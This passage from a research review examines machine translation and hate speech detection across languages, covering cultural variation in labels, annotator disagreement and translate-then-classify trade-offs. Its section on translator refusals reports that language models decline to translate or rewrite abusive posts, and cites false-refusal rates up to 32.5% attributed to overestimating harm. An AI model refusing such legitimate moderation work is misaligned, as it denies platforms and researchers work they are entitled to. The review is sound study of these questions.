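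The models did better when asked only whether the original was toxic. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly for 73% of the sentences and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 for 75%, on a balanced test where guessing would give about 50%. These figures are not directly comparable with the translation scores, since a yes-or-no question is much easier. They suggest that a model can often recognise a toxic sentence it cannot translate, and a system that checks only the translation would lose that advantage.

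Native speakers can struggle with Chouxiang too. In a small trial where people chose the expression that best completed a conversation, three participants who knew the subculture were right at least 95% of the time, compared with 64% for two who did not. Doubao-Seed-1.8 scored 78% and GPT-5.2 scored 56%. A moderator who is fluent in Chinese but unfamiliar with Chouxiang may therefore be little better than the software at spotting a bad translation.

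### Keeping the insults in Singlish

Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, mixes English with Malay, Hokkien (a Chinese language) and other languages. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* describes an attempt to translate Singlish posts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil without making them milder. Ordinary translation failed partly because the safety filters in language models toned down offensive wording. The models also misread slang. One sentence in the study accuses someone of acting like a "buaya", which is Malay for crocodile and Singlish for a womaniser. In one candidate Tamil translation, the person behaves like a crocodile, while another uses a Tamil word for womaniser.

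The researchers' solution was to put good translations in the prompt as examples. They chose 20 Singlish sentences, a balance of harmless and harmful ones, and three language models translated each of them. Annotators then voted in three rounds:

1. They selected every acceptable translation, or wrote their own if none captured the meaning and tone.
2. They picked up to two from a shortlist of the two most popular machine translations and any human ones.
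3. They chose a single best version, and the one with the most votes became the example.

Machine translations were chosen for nine of the 20 sentences in Chinese and nine in Tamil, but for only two in Malay. The Malay annotators often replaced standard spellings with colloquial ones that better matched the tone of the original. For each new post, the system then added the most similar examples to a prompt, with instructions to analyse the tone before translating and not to make the post more polite.

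OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did best in an automatic comparison of four models, so the researchers had people rate 200 of its translations from 1 to 5 for meaning and tone. The last column below shows an automatic check on the same model, which translates each translation back into Singlish and scores its similarity to the original from 0 to 100.

| Language | Rating of machine translations | Rating of the 20 human-checked examples | Back-translation similarity |
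|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 3.83 | 4.07 | 77.10 |
| Malay | 4.09 | 4.08 | 80.14 |
| Tamil | 2.49 | 3.30 | 80.54 |

The Chinese and Malay translations came close to the human-checked examples in quality. The Tamil ones were much worse, and raters complained that they softened insults and used polite substitutes even where the basic meaning was right. Yet the automatic check gave Tamil the highest score of the three. A developer relying on it would have had no warning that the Tamil translations were losing the abuse.

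The researchers offer two explanations for the Tamil result. Singlish slang often has no direct Tamil equivalent, and there were only two Tamil raters, who tended to give low marks. The volunteers who chose the examples may also have softened the language when they translated it. They came from public-sector organisations and, according to the researchers, applied stricter moral standards to the translations they wrote. This may help explain why even the human-checked Tamil examples averaged only 3.30.

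Nobody rated translations made without the examples, so it is unclear how much the examples helped. For Chinese, an automatic measure of similarity to the original was 67.2 without examples and about 70 with them, but the two tests may not have used the same sentences. The number of examples seems to matter little. The researchers report that ten worked best for Malay, but ten has the lowest Malay score of the four options they list, and all four scores are within one point. They did not run a hate speech classifier on the translations, so the effect on detection is unknown.

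### Translating into a dialect

Developers who train on translated data may need to translate English examples into the dialect that users write. *AlexandriaX 2026* (El Mekki, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on translation into and between Arabic dialects. One task used part of Magdy and colleagues' data, which contains English sentences that language models translated into Egyptian, Emirati, Mauritanian, Moroccan and Palestinian Arabic. *TTLab at AlexandriaX-2026* (Abusaleh, Verma and Mehler, 2026) reports that the 1,125 training sentences contain 1,997 marked errors, of which 57.9% are sociolinguistic and 24.3% semantic. Every sentence in this set has at least one error, so the percentages do not show how often translation fails.

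A sociolinguistic error uses the wrong kind of language for the situation, such as standard Arabic in place of Emirati. In Magdy and colleagues' full data, intrusions of standard Arabic made up 35.62% of the errors in translations from English, and use of the wrong dialect made up another 21.29%. Sociolinguistic errors accounted for 81.5% of errors in Mauritanian, compared with about 40% in Moroccan and Egyptian.

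This kind of error usually leaves the meaning intact, so the label from the English example still fits. But a classifier trained on the translations would learn to recognise abuse in standard Arabic and might miss it in the dialect. Semantic errors are less common in this data, but they can make the label wrong. The data is ordinary dialogue, and insults could well produce a different mix of errors.

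In another task, teams translated English conversations into 13 Arabic varieties. The winning system averaged 33.49 on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. It scored 42.92 for Syrian Arabic but only 20.18 for Mauritanian. Low overlap does not prove that a translation is bad, because dialects have no fixed spelling and a sentence can have several good translations. Magdy and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.29, between this measure and the linguists' scores.

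Developers also cannot simply reuse examples from one dialect in another. In the competition's test on banking queries in six dialects, copying a query unchanged scored 12.81 on the same scale, while the best translation system scored 28.40.

Automatically finding and discarding bad translations is not yet reliable. The best error-finding system in the competition, which combined GPT-5.5 with a smaller Arabic model, scored 49.82 out of 100, the average of its F1 scores for locating errors (54.26) and identifying their type (45.38). It named the right type for about 75% of the errors it located correctly, so locating errors was the harder part.

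## Can a correct translation still produce a wrong verdict?

A Korean commenter tells women that if they insist on equality, they should agree to female conscription. South Korea conscripts only men, so the remark belongs to a local argument about feminism, and the Korean dataset it comes from labels it as hate speech. Google's English translation keeps the meaning, so a tool that looks for translation errors would have found nothing to correct, but an English classifier classified the translation as harmless.

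This is one of several such examples that Lee, Jung and Oh give in *Hate Speech Classifiers are Culturally Insensitive* (2023). A verdict depends partly on things outside the words of a post, such as how harsh a term sounds to the people who use it, whom it usually targets and what events it brings to mind. An accurate translation can lose all of these.

### Force and history

Some words are insults in one culture and fairly harmless in another. Bokaei and colleagues found that Indonesian and Malay posts use "dog" and "devil" as slurs. Both words have exact English equivalents, but English speakers also use them affectionately, as in "lucky dog" and "cheeky devil", so they give an English classifier weaker evidence of hate. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of test sentences for Southeast Asian languages, reports the same problem with adapting English examples. Its Indonesian annotators said that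 certain insults do not translate and that, because of local sensitivities, similar sentences felt different depending on the group they mentioned.

Whether a phrase is hateful can depend more on the history behind it than on any single word. In *Multi3Hate* (2024), Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher showed people in five countries a meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne". Only the German annotators considered it hate speech. After New Year's Eve 2015, Cologne recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and a dispute over Germany's refugee policy followed. The caption is easy to translate, but a reader who has never heard of these events may see only a remark about holiday plans.

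### Swearing that is not hate speech

Ordinary swearing can cause the opposite mistake. Italians use "porca puttana" much as English speakers use "bloody hell", although its literal meaning is an insult to women. *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection* (Nozza, 2021) tested whether multilingual BERT, then a standard choice, could distinguish such swearing from misogyny when detecting misogynistic tweets. The test used direct transfer, so the model read the tweets in the original Italian.

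Of the 1,000 Italian test tweets, 294 contained a taboo interjection of this kind. A version of the model trained only on other languages labelled 9 of them correctly, while a version trained on Italian labelled 291 correctly. One tweet that the first version wrongly flagged as misogynistic asked how the hell anyone could break a washing machine. The gap was smaller for the 627 tweets containing a similar Spanish word, with 58% labelled correctly after training only on other languages and 82% after training on Spanish. These words are far more common in the test sets than in everyday posts, partly because the datasets' creators searched for tweets by keyword.

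The interjections explain much, but not all, of the model's poor performance on Italian misogyny. A version trained on English had a macro F1 of 0.45, compared with 0.81 for the Italian version. When Nozza removed the interjections from the data, the English version's score rose to 0.66. Adding a random 1% of the Italian training set, about 25 tweets, to English and Spanish training data had a similar effect. For hate speech against immigrants, the initial gap was much smaller (0.59 against 0.78).

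This experiment involved no translation, so a system can make this mistake without a translation error. A good translation might have prevented it. "How the hell can you break the washing machine?" contains nothing that an English classifier should take for misogyny, but a word-for-word translation would keep the insult. The result is also five years old. Multilingual BERT was trained on Wikipedia, which contains little swearing. Current language models are trained on far more informal Italian and probably make this mistake less often.

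### Groups that only one society targets

Lee, Jung and Oh tried to measure how much detection worsens when hate speech comes from another culture. They trained separate Korean, English and Arabic classifiers, each on a dataset from its own language, and used Google's service to translate each test set into the other two languages. To limit translation errors, they translated every post back into its original language and discarded those that had changed too much, which left about 90%.

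The table shows the F1 of each classifier, with the share of hateful posts it missed in brackets.

| Original language of the posts | Korean classifier | English classifier | Arabic classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.81 (32%) | 0.59 (76%) | 0.49 (91%) |
| English | 0.56 (77%) | 0.87 (18%) | 0.45 (91%) |
| Arabic | 0.56 (90%) | 0.60 (83%) | 0.81 (39%) |

F1 scores fell from 0.81–0.87 to 0.45–0.60. These must be macro F1 scores, because a classifier that misses 91% of hateful posts could not score above 0.17 on the hateful class alone. The false-negative rates therefore show more clearly how badly the classifiers failed. False positives became rarer, which suggests that the classifiers were flagging very few posts of any kind rather than guessing.

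Part of the explanation is that the classifiers weren't trained on enough hate speech against some targets. The English classifier missed more than 85% of the hate speech against Korean Chinese people (ethnic Koreans from China), while the Korean classifier missed 34%. Yet on Korean posts attacking Black people, the two did almost equally well, missing 32% and 27%. Google translated both sets of posts, so poor translation alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The English training data contained a lot of hate speech against Black people but little against Korean Chinese people.

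The same thing happened in other directions. The Korean and Arabic classifiers missed over 95% of the English posts attacking victims of mass shootings, compared with 23% for the English classifier. The Arabic test set had 19 hateful posts about social classes, a category that includes Bedouins, traditionally nomadic Arabs. The English classifier missed all 19 and the Korean one missed 18.

It is harder to say how much of the overall drop is cultural. Lee, Jung and Oh read a sample of the translations that had passed their filter and found that only about 70% properly conveyed the original meaning. If the other 30% had lost all their abuse, and the English classifier had otherwise done as well on Korean posts as the Korean one, it would have missed about 52% of the hateful posts. It actually missed 76%. This suggests that mistranslation was not the only cause, although hateful posts may well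 be harder to translate than the average post in the sample.

Differences between the datasets could account for some of the rest. According to *xList-Hate* (2026), classifiers often learn shortcuts that work only on the dataset they were trained on. An English classifier might therefore also have done badly on a second English dataset, but the study doesn't include that comparison. Only about 11% of the Arabic test posts were hateful, compared with 41% of the English ones. If the training data had a similar mix, the Arabic classifier would have learned to flag posts rarely, whatever culture they came from.

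This also weakens another of the study's conclusions. The Arabic classifier missed at least 95% of the Korean hate speech against women, even though gender was the most common theme of the hateful Arabic training posts. Lee, Jung and Oh infer that Korean and Arabic speakers have different standards for what counts as hateful towards women. That may be true, but the classifier missed at least 86% of the Korean posts in every category.

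The targets of hateful comments can differ between languages even within one country. Ferrara (2026), in *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, examined English, Chinese and Malay comments from 2025 on mostly Singaporean pages and channels. A language model searched 1.76 million comments that mentioned any of 11 groups, such as migrant workers or mainland Chinese people, and confirmed 3,323 as hateful. Ferrara then measured how strongly the content of these comments depended on their language, using Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (the strongest possible).

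| What the comments had in common or not | Cramér's V |
|---|---|
| The group attacked | 0.25 |
| The threat the group supposedly poses | 0.15 |
| The moral values the comment appeals to | 0.08 |
| The emotion expressed | 0.07 |

Commenters in the three languages differed more in whom they attacked than in how they attacked them. If this holds elsewhere, a classifier that learns the general form of hate speech should transfer better than one that learns the names of particular groups. However, the model worked from English machine translations of the Chinese and Malay comments. Translation may have reduced differences in tone and made the emotions and moral language look more alike than they were.

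### Reclaimed words

Some members of a group use a slur for themselves, often to express pride or friendship. "Queer" is an English example. A translator may choose a word in another language that is just as rude as "queer" used to be but that nobody has reclaimed. The translation would be correct according to the dictionary, but it would turn a friendly message into an insult. The opposite can also happen, if a translator replaces a word that is still hostile with one that English speakers now use casually.

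The right verdict on a post depends largely on who wrote it, and the text may not reveal that in any language. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to judge English posts containing slurs against Black people, LGBTQIA+ people or women. Each annotator judged 100 posts containing slurs against their own community. For each post, they said whether they would report it as hate speech if its author belonged to that community, and whether they would if the author did not.

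Members of the same community often disagreed. Their agreement scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Agreement on whether to report the post was only slightly higher when they were told to assume that the author was a member (0.18) than when they were told to assume the author was an outsider (0.15). For the n-word and the f-word, ratings from Perspective API were closer to the judgements people made when they assumed the author was an outsider. A platform that relies on Perspective API may therefore remove posts by the people it is trying to protect.

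The study is small, and Chance and colleagues recruited through networks for people who work in AI, so the exact figures may not apply more widely. They chose posts that another classifier had rated either very toxic or not toxic at all, which also makes the sample unusual. Still, the low agreement shows that hiring annotators from the targeted group doesn't guarantee a reliable label.

### The same post in different countries

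The clearest way to isolate the effect of culture is to give people in different countries the same content, and two projects have done this on a reasonable scale. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts. All the annotators read the posts in English, so translation played no part. Multi3Hate, the source of the Cologne meme, has 300 memes with captions in five languages. Google translated the captions from English, and two native speakers per language checked and corrected them.

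In both projects, at least five people from each country judged each item, and the majority decided that country's label.

| | CREHate | Multi3Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa, US | China, Germany, India, Mexico, US |
| All five countries agree | 56.2% | 44% |
| Average agreement between two countries | 78.8% | 74% |
| Highest agreement | 83.7% (Australia and Britain) | 78% (US and Germany) |
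| Lowest agreement | 74.0% (Singapore and South Africa) | 67% (US and India) |
| Agreement between two random mixed groups | 81% | 79% |

The last row provides a baseline for the others. Both teams formed random groups of five annotations without regard to nationality and checked how often two such groups reached the same verdict. Even these groups disagreed on about a fifth of the items. The average pair of countries agreed only 2 points less often than the random groups in CREHate and 5 points less often in Multi3Hate, so much of the disagreement between countries is probably disagreement between individuals. Nationality matters more for some pairs, such as the US and India, which agreed 12 points less often than the random groups.

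This comparison may understate the effect of culture because the random groups mixed nationalities. Two groups from the same country might agree more often than the random groups did, but neither project reports same-country agreement.

Countries disagreed more about some subjects than others. In Multi3Hate, average agreement was 78% for memes about religion but 61% for the LGBTQ+ category, where the US and China agreed on only 42%. That category covers one topic, transgender people, and probably contains about 20 memes, so the figure is imprecise. CREHate's results suggest that local content is harder for outsiders to judge. Countries agreed on 80% of the posts from an existing, mainly American dataset and 76% of those collected with local search terms from the other four countries.

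Bui and colleagues also asked seven people to explain why Americans and Indians had given conflicting labels. All seven spoke Hindi and English, and each was born in one of the two countries and lived in the other. Cultural differences, such as attitudes to minorities, social norms, political history, and stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries, accounted for 84.6% of the explanations. Another 10.3% concerned ambiguous annotations, and only 5.2% involved language errors.

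This is good evidence that correct translations can receive conflicting verdicts, but the 5.2% is a poor guide to ordinary machine translation. People had corrected the captions, and the researchers had excluded wordplay because it is hard to translate. The explanations are also opinions that a few people gave afterwards, without having to choose between culture and personal taste.

In CREHate, where mistranslation was impossible, two of the researchers examined 400 posts whose labels differed between countries. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreements to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. Sarcasm was the most common specific reason, followed by personal bias on divisive topics and by swearing. People within a single country might also disagree about some of these posts.

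### Which languages transfer well?

If cultures differ in whom they attack and what they find offensive, a classifier should transfer best between languages whose speakers are similar in both. The 14-language experiment by Bokaei and colleagues, which involved no translation, partly tests this.

They identified five clusters of languages that transfer well to each other:

- Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian
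- Urdu, Hindi and Bengali
- Indonesian and Malay
- Korean and Chinese
- English, French, Spanish and German

Within some clusters, training on another language worked as well as training on the target language. A model trained on Urdu had a macro F1 of 85 on Hindi and 79 on Bengali, the same as models trained on those languages. Indonesian training data was as good as Malay data for detecting hate speech in Malay (78). Malay training data worked much less well for Indonesian (63), possibly because the Malay dataset has fewer hateful examples. Scores across clusters could be very low, such as 38 for a model trained on Chinese and tested on Arabic.

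Bokaei and colleagues tested three possible explanations on all 182 combinations of training and test language. Linguistic similarity, based on features such as grammar and language family, was the strongest predictor, but its rank correlation of 0.46 is moderate and leaves most of the variation unexplained. Overlap in the years when the posts were collected had a correlation of 0.35, and the difference in the number of hateful training examples had a weak negative correlation (−0.19).

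Some successful pairs are not closely related. Persian and Indonesian belong to different language families, and their posts came from different years, yet a model trained on Indonesian scored 79 on Persian, compared with 80 for the model trained on Persian. After reading examples, Bokaei and colleagues suggest that shared culture may help, for instance because religious and political attacks take similar forms in both languages. They present this as a hypothesis, since they did not measure cultural similarity. Differences between the datasets could also produce the same pattern. Speakers of closely related languages, such as Urdu and Hindi, often share much of their culture too, so the correlation with linguistic similarity may partly reflect culture.

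The examples suggest that explicit abuse transfers between languages more easily than allusions and sarcasm, which seem to require much more local knowledge. A model trained on Persian recognised a French death wish that included a racial insult, despite the distance between the languages. A model trained on Spanish caught crude Chinese insults against feminists but missed a comment blaming a woman's family for ruining an emperor's reputation, a historical reference used to belittle women. Models trained on Korean did better with such allusions. The Urdu model often missed Bengali sarcasm that the Bengali model detected. However, the researchers picked these examples by hand and did not count how often each kind transferred.

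The clusters may be useful even if nobody can fully explain them. Training one model on all the languages in a cluster raised scores by about 3 points on average, according to the study's results table (the figure in its text is 5.62). Combining all 14 full datasets instead lowered the scores for Persian and Malay by 16 points each. The researchers chose the clusters after seeing which languages transferred well, so some improvement was to be expected, but it remained when they left a language out of training and tested the model on it.

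### Disagreement within one dialect

A platform might try to avoid these problems by asking people who share the writer's dialect and country to judge its comments. *What Majority Labels Hide* used this approach for 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three people judged whether each comment was sexist. All three were citizens of the country whose dialect they were reading, had been born there and still lived there.

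The annotators all agreed on 65.9% of the comments and split two to one on the other 34.1%. Splits were most common for Saudi comments (37.8%) and least common for Egyptian ones (29.5%). Carelessness probably doesn't explain them, because every annotator got at least 95% right on a set of clear-cut comments used as a check. The annotators seem to have had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist. One Moroccan annotator considered about a third of the comments sexist, while another considered more than half sexist.

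The researchers deliberately included many comments that a language model had flagged as possibly sexist, so a random sample would probably produce less disagreement. The dataset also doesn't show whether Saudis, Egyptians and Moroccans have different standards. Each group judged only comments in its own dialect, so a difference between groups could come from the people or the comments.

The study also tested a recent language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The older classifiers described above missed hate speech that depended on local knowledge, whereas GPT-5.6 Terra flagged comments as sexist that local readers did not consider sexist. One comment told a woman that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women and not a choice. All three Egyptian annotators labelled it "not sexist", but the model flagged it. In a sample of 89 comments that the model had wrongly flagged and smaller Arabic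 classifiers had not, 35 gave religious or modesty advice. The annotators had unanimously labelled 23 of those 35 "not sexist".

The model was given the comments in Arabic and the same definition of sexism as the annotators, so neither translation nor a missing definition explains these errors. The model may be biased against religious content, or its labels may reflect a different view of gender roles. The researchers say they cannot tell which from their data. Some readers outside the three countries, and perhaps some within them, would agree with the model's labels.

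### Is there always one correct label?

The right verdict is clear for some posts. No Italian speaker would call the washing machine tweet misogynistic, so a translation or classifier that makes it look misogynistic has failed. For other posts, the verdict depends on whose standard applies. *xList-Hate* notes that legal, institutional and academic definitions of hate speech differ substantially in what they cover and in how serious an offence must be before anyone enforces the rule. Even with an agreed definition, a platform has to decide whose reading of the post counts.

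American and Indian majority labels matched for 67% of the memes in Multi3Hate. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the American majority's labels would therefore be wrong on a third of the memes by the Indian majority's standard, even with flawless translations from Hindi. Real models have also tended to match American labels more often. In 2024, GPT-4o's verdicts on the English memes matched the American labels 75.8% of the time and the Indian ones 63.1%. On CREHate's English posts, the older GPT-4 matched American labels 80.6% of the time and Singaporean ones 74.7%. Telling GPT-4 which country to consider made little difference.

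One reasonable policy is to use the judgement of the community where the post appeared, as its members are the most likely to understand the post and be harmed by it. By that standard, the Cologne meme is hate speech in Germany, and a moderator elsewhere needs an explanation of the reference as well as a translation. The policy is harder to apply to a post in English that people read in five countries, or to a slur that its targets disagree about. It could also protect prejudice that most people in a community share. A majority of annotators may consider an attack on a minority acceptable because few of them belong to that minority.

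When annotators disagree about a comment, a change of verdict after translation isn't necessarily an error. If two of three people call a comment sexist, the dataset records it as sexist, and a classifier that gives the third person's answer is marked wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller Arabic classifiers got 30% to 45% of the divided comments wrong, compared with 9% to 23% of the unanimous ones. Some of these "errors" match a local annotator's judgment. An experiment that measures the damage from translation by counting changed verdicts will include such cases unless it also reports how far the annotators agreed.

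Developers can preserve disagreement among annotators by training a classifier on the share who chose each label, so that a two-to-one split counts as two-thirds sexist. In the Arabic study, this generally brought the smaller classifiers' predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on divided comments but further from them on unanimous ones. None of the models reliably predicted which comments would divide people, so a platform could not depend on them to identify the posts that most need a human decision.

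## What does it cost to translate posts before checking them?

Suppose a platform translates every incoming post into English before a classifier checks it. The classifier catches 90% of the hateful posts that keep their force in translation. But the translator softens 20% of hateful posts, and the classifier catches only 30% of those. In this invented example, recall is:

(0.8 × 90%) + (0.2 × 30%) = 78%

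Softening therefore causes the platform to miss 12 more of every 100 hateful posts. This increase is the share of hateful posts that are softened multiplied by the difference between the two catch rates, here 0.2 × 60 percentage points.

Whether catching 78% of hateful posts is acceptable depends on the platform's alternative. If its only other option is a classifier that catches 60% in the original language, translating is better, provided it doesn't cause many more false positives. If the platform could train a classifier in the original language that catches 85%, not translating would be better. If the alternative catches 70%, translating is better as long as the translator softens less than a third of hateful posts.

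*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) says that translating posts before checking them may be competitive because English classifiers are comparatively mature, but warns against treating translation as a neutral preparatory step. In one experiment, translating first improved results in most languages, while in others it worsened them in every language tested.

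### Compared with classifiers that read the original

The broadest evidence for translation comes from *Translate, then Detect*, in which Bell, Sánchez and colleagues tested 17 languages. They translated posts into English with five systems, scored the translations with four English-capable classifiers, and kept the best combination for each language. They compared that combination with two kinds of classifier that read the original posts. Off-the-shelf classifiers were trained on other sources, such as social media posts when the test posts were video comments, while purpose-trained classifiers were trained on the same dataset as the test posts.

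Translation beat the best off-the-shelf classifier in 13 of 16 languages, but it beat the best purpose-trained classifier in only 3 of the 7 languages that had one. The table shows each method's AUC in those seven languages.

| Language | Purpose-trained | Off-the-shelf | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.88 | – | 0.99 |
| French | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
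| Italian | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

The figure "3 of 7" understates how well translation did. It matched the purpose-trained classifier to two decimal places in French and Italian, and was only 0.01 behind in Spanish. It did much worse only in Russian. The Amharic result is surprisingly good, given that Amharic has the least web text of the 17 languages and that the translator was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. That result needs repeating on other Amharic posts before anyone relies on it.

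Four of translation's 13 wins over off-the-shelf classifiers were in languages where both methods had an AUC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu). Both methods also scored below 0.5 in Hindi and Hebrew, where translation did not win. These scores are odd because they are the best that any combination achieved, and a useless classifier should score about 0.5. Five of the six languages come from a single dataset, so its labels may have been reversed during processing. Whatever the cause, the results in these six languages provide little evidence about translation. In the other ten, translation won in every language except Arabic, with an average gain of about 0.10. The main finding therefore still holds, but mostly for languages with plenty of text.

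The comparison also favored translation because Bell and colleagues could choose from 20 combinations of translator and English classifier, whereas Thai, for example, had only one classifier that worked on the original text. To reduce this advantage, they ran a second comparison in which they used the same multilingual classifier on both the original and translated posts. Translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages, although they again picked the best translator for each.

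Translation helped more when the translations were better and when the language had more text on the web. Bell and colleagues conclude that translation could widen the gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages. This is plausible, since translation systems learn from text, but the link with web text is weaker evidence than it seems. It rests on 12 languages, and the six with the least text are the same six that scored below 0.5. The link with translation quality rests on seven languages, only one of which (Hindi) is among those six.

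Four of the six authors work at Meta, which made some of the translation systems in the study, but there is little sign that this affected the results. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the best translator for nine languages, and Meta's dedicated translation system, NLLB, was the best for none. The age of the classifiers matters more, because they are small models of a kind that dates from around 2020, and newer models handle other languages much better.

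### When the translator refuses

Language models sometimes decline to translate abusive posts. If the system passes the refusal to the classifier, the classifier will probably rate the polite apology as harmless. In the opening example, if the translator refused 5% of hateful posts, recall would fall from 78% to about 74%.

Refusal rates vary widely between experiments. When Bell and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the translator, it refused Thai posts far more often than any others. The rates were a few per cent at most for languages such as Spanish and German, and a small fraction of 1% for languages such as Arabic and Amharic. An automatic detector counted the refusals, and people checked a sample of those it flagged. All the Thai and German cases in the sample were real refusals, but only 40% of the Levantine Arabic ones were, so the true Arabic rate was even lower. The model may have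 refused less in some languages because it recognised less of the abuse, but the study did not test this.

The same Llama model refused only two of roughly 4,500 posts in the Urdu study by Kara-Isitt and colleagues. GPT-4o refused most often, at about 0.5%. Rates were similar in *MultiSlav*, where GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 109 sentences (0.55%) and PaLM-2 for 23 (0.12%). Most of the *MultiSlav* sentences contained no abuse, so those figures don't show how often the models would have refused hate speech.

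Results from a related task suggest that hate speech could provoke more refusals than general toxicity. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often nine models refused to rewrite abusive English posts in inoffensive language. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 20.1% on two of the three datasets. They were higher on the third, HateXplain, reaching 26.4% for Mistral and 32.5% for Mixtral. The paper attributes this to HateXplain containing many more names of social groups, which lead models to overestimate the harm. A translator that reacted the same way would be most likely to refuse posts that mention social groups, and those mentions help distinguish hate speech from ordinary rudeness. However, models may treat translation requests differently from rewriting requests.

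### The same model on both versions

Comparing two classifiers mixes the effect of translation with the difference in their quality. Some researchers have instead given one model both the original and the translation.

In *Is Hate Lost in Translation?*, Chan, Nguyen and Joshi (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to detect hate speech against LGBTQIA+ people in Italian, Chinese and code-mixed English-Tamil posts, then to translate the posts into English and classify the translations. The F1 scores here are for the hateful class only.

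| Posts | Recall, original | Recall, translated | F1, original | F1, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Chinese | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| English-Tamil | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

Translation lowered both scores in all three cases. For English-Tamil, judging by the recall figures, the model caught 323 of 649 hateful comments in the original and only 191 in translation. False positives also fell, from about 810 to 350, because the model flagged fewer comments overall. Chan and colleagues suggest that translation may help with code-mixed text, since another measure, Cohen's kappa, rose slightly. A platform short of moderators might welcome fewer false positives, but it would miss 132 more hateful comments.

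They also report that the largest loss was for Chinese, where kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.25. The 0.25 is probably a copying error, because the same unrounded value, 0.2463, appears for English-Tamil, and the precision and recall reported for the Chinese translations imply a kappa of about 0.50. The loss for Chinese was therefore probably fairly modest.

Native speakers checked the misclassified posts for translation errors, and in several of their examples the translation lost the target of the abuse. A Chinese abbreviation for gay men became "men", so an attack on gay men's shamelessness turned into a complaint about men in general. A southern Italian slur became "a rich man", apparently because it resembles the Italian word for "rich". In Tamil, the number 9 can be an insult for transgender people, but the model translated a comment calling someone a 9 as "you are a 9 out of 10". It also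 mistook a word meaning "with a slipper" for a person's name, so a threat to hit someone became a wish to talk to them. The paper gives no count of how many misclassifications such errors caused.

Translation still lowered performance when the classifier was trained for the task. Chan and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 on original posts and another on translated ones, and tested each on posts of the same kind. Using the originals gave higher F1 scores in Italian (0.84 against 0.74), Chinese (0.81 against 0.77) and English-Tamil (0.54 against 0.40).

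Translation also made detection worse in an experiment on memes. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, tested seven general-purpose models on six datasets of memes made by speakers of Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. They gave each model the memes with either the original captions or Google Translate versions. All seven models did best with the original captions, though still not especially well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average macro F1, 0.67, but with English instructions and no examples it missed half of the hateful Arabic memes and 70% of the hateful Bengali ones.

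Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to lost meaning. Translations from Bengali into English often lost the signs of sarcasm, and translations from Arabic turned dialect phrases and references to regional politics into neutral statements. Both errors can hide hate speech. In another example, a literal translation from Arabic led a model to flag a harmless joke as hatred of women. The joke, a meme, is about a partner who complains during an argument, "You made me hate girls." Arabic speakers would understand this as an exaggeration, roughly "you've put me off dating".

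To check the translations, two native speakers per language pair rated 50 captions on a four-level scale, with 4 the best. Their ratings for how well the English translations kept the meaning were 4.00 for German, 3.75 for Arabic, 3.11 for Italian, 3.00 for Bengali and 2.89 for Spanish. The researchers say this supports their explanation that mistranslation made the models do worse, but mistranslation cannot explain the worse results on the German translations if those lost no meaning.

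There are at least two other possible explanations. One is chance, since the published German scores are consistent with a test of only 19 memes. The other is that the researchers translated the caption but left any text inside the image in the original language. A model might receive an English caption with German text in the image, and the mismatch could cause errors. In other memes, the untranslated text may have repeated the caption and supplied meaning that the translation had lost. Either way, the experiment is a poor guide to how much translation harms hate detection in ordinary text posts.

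Detection also gets worse when posts are translated out of English. Dmonte, Satapara and colleagues (2025), in *On the effects of machine translation on offensive language detection*, translated English posts into Arabic, Spanish, Hindi, Marathi and Sinhala with several freely available systems. Classifiers identified offensive language better in original posts than in machine-translated ones. The translated posts also had to go through classifiers for languages with less training data, so the study only partly matches the situation of a platform that translates into English.

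Careful human translation may lose much less. In their tweet study, Usman and colleagues had bilingual experts translate 510 tweets into English so that the English, Spanish and Urdu annotators could all label them. Agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.82 when each team labelled tweets in its own language. This suggests that much of the abuse remained recognisable in English. But the annotators had trained together on translated examples, and the researchers collected many of the tweets by searching for swear words, which are easier to recognise than allusions.

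### What does a changed label mean?

Kara-Isitt and colleagues measured how often translation changes the label a model gives a post. Five language models labelled posts from five Urdu datasets as hateful, offensive or normal. Each model then translated the posts into English and labelled its own translations.

| Model | Label changed | Flagged only in English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% |
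| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.6% | 9.9% |

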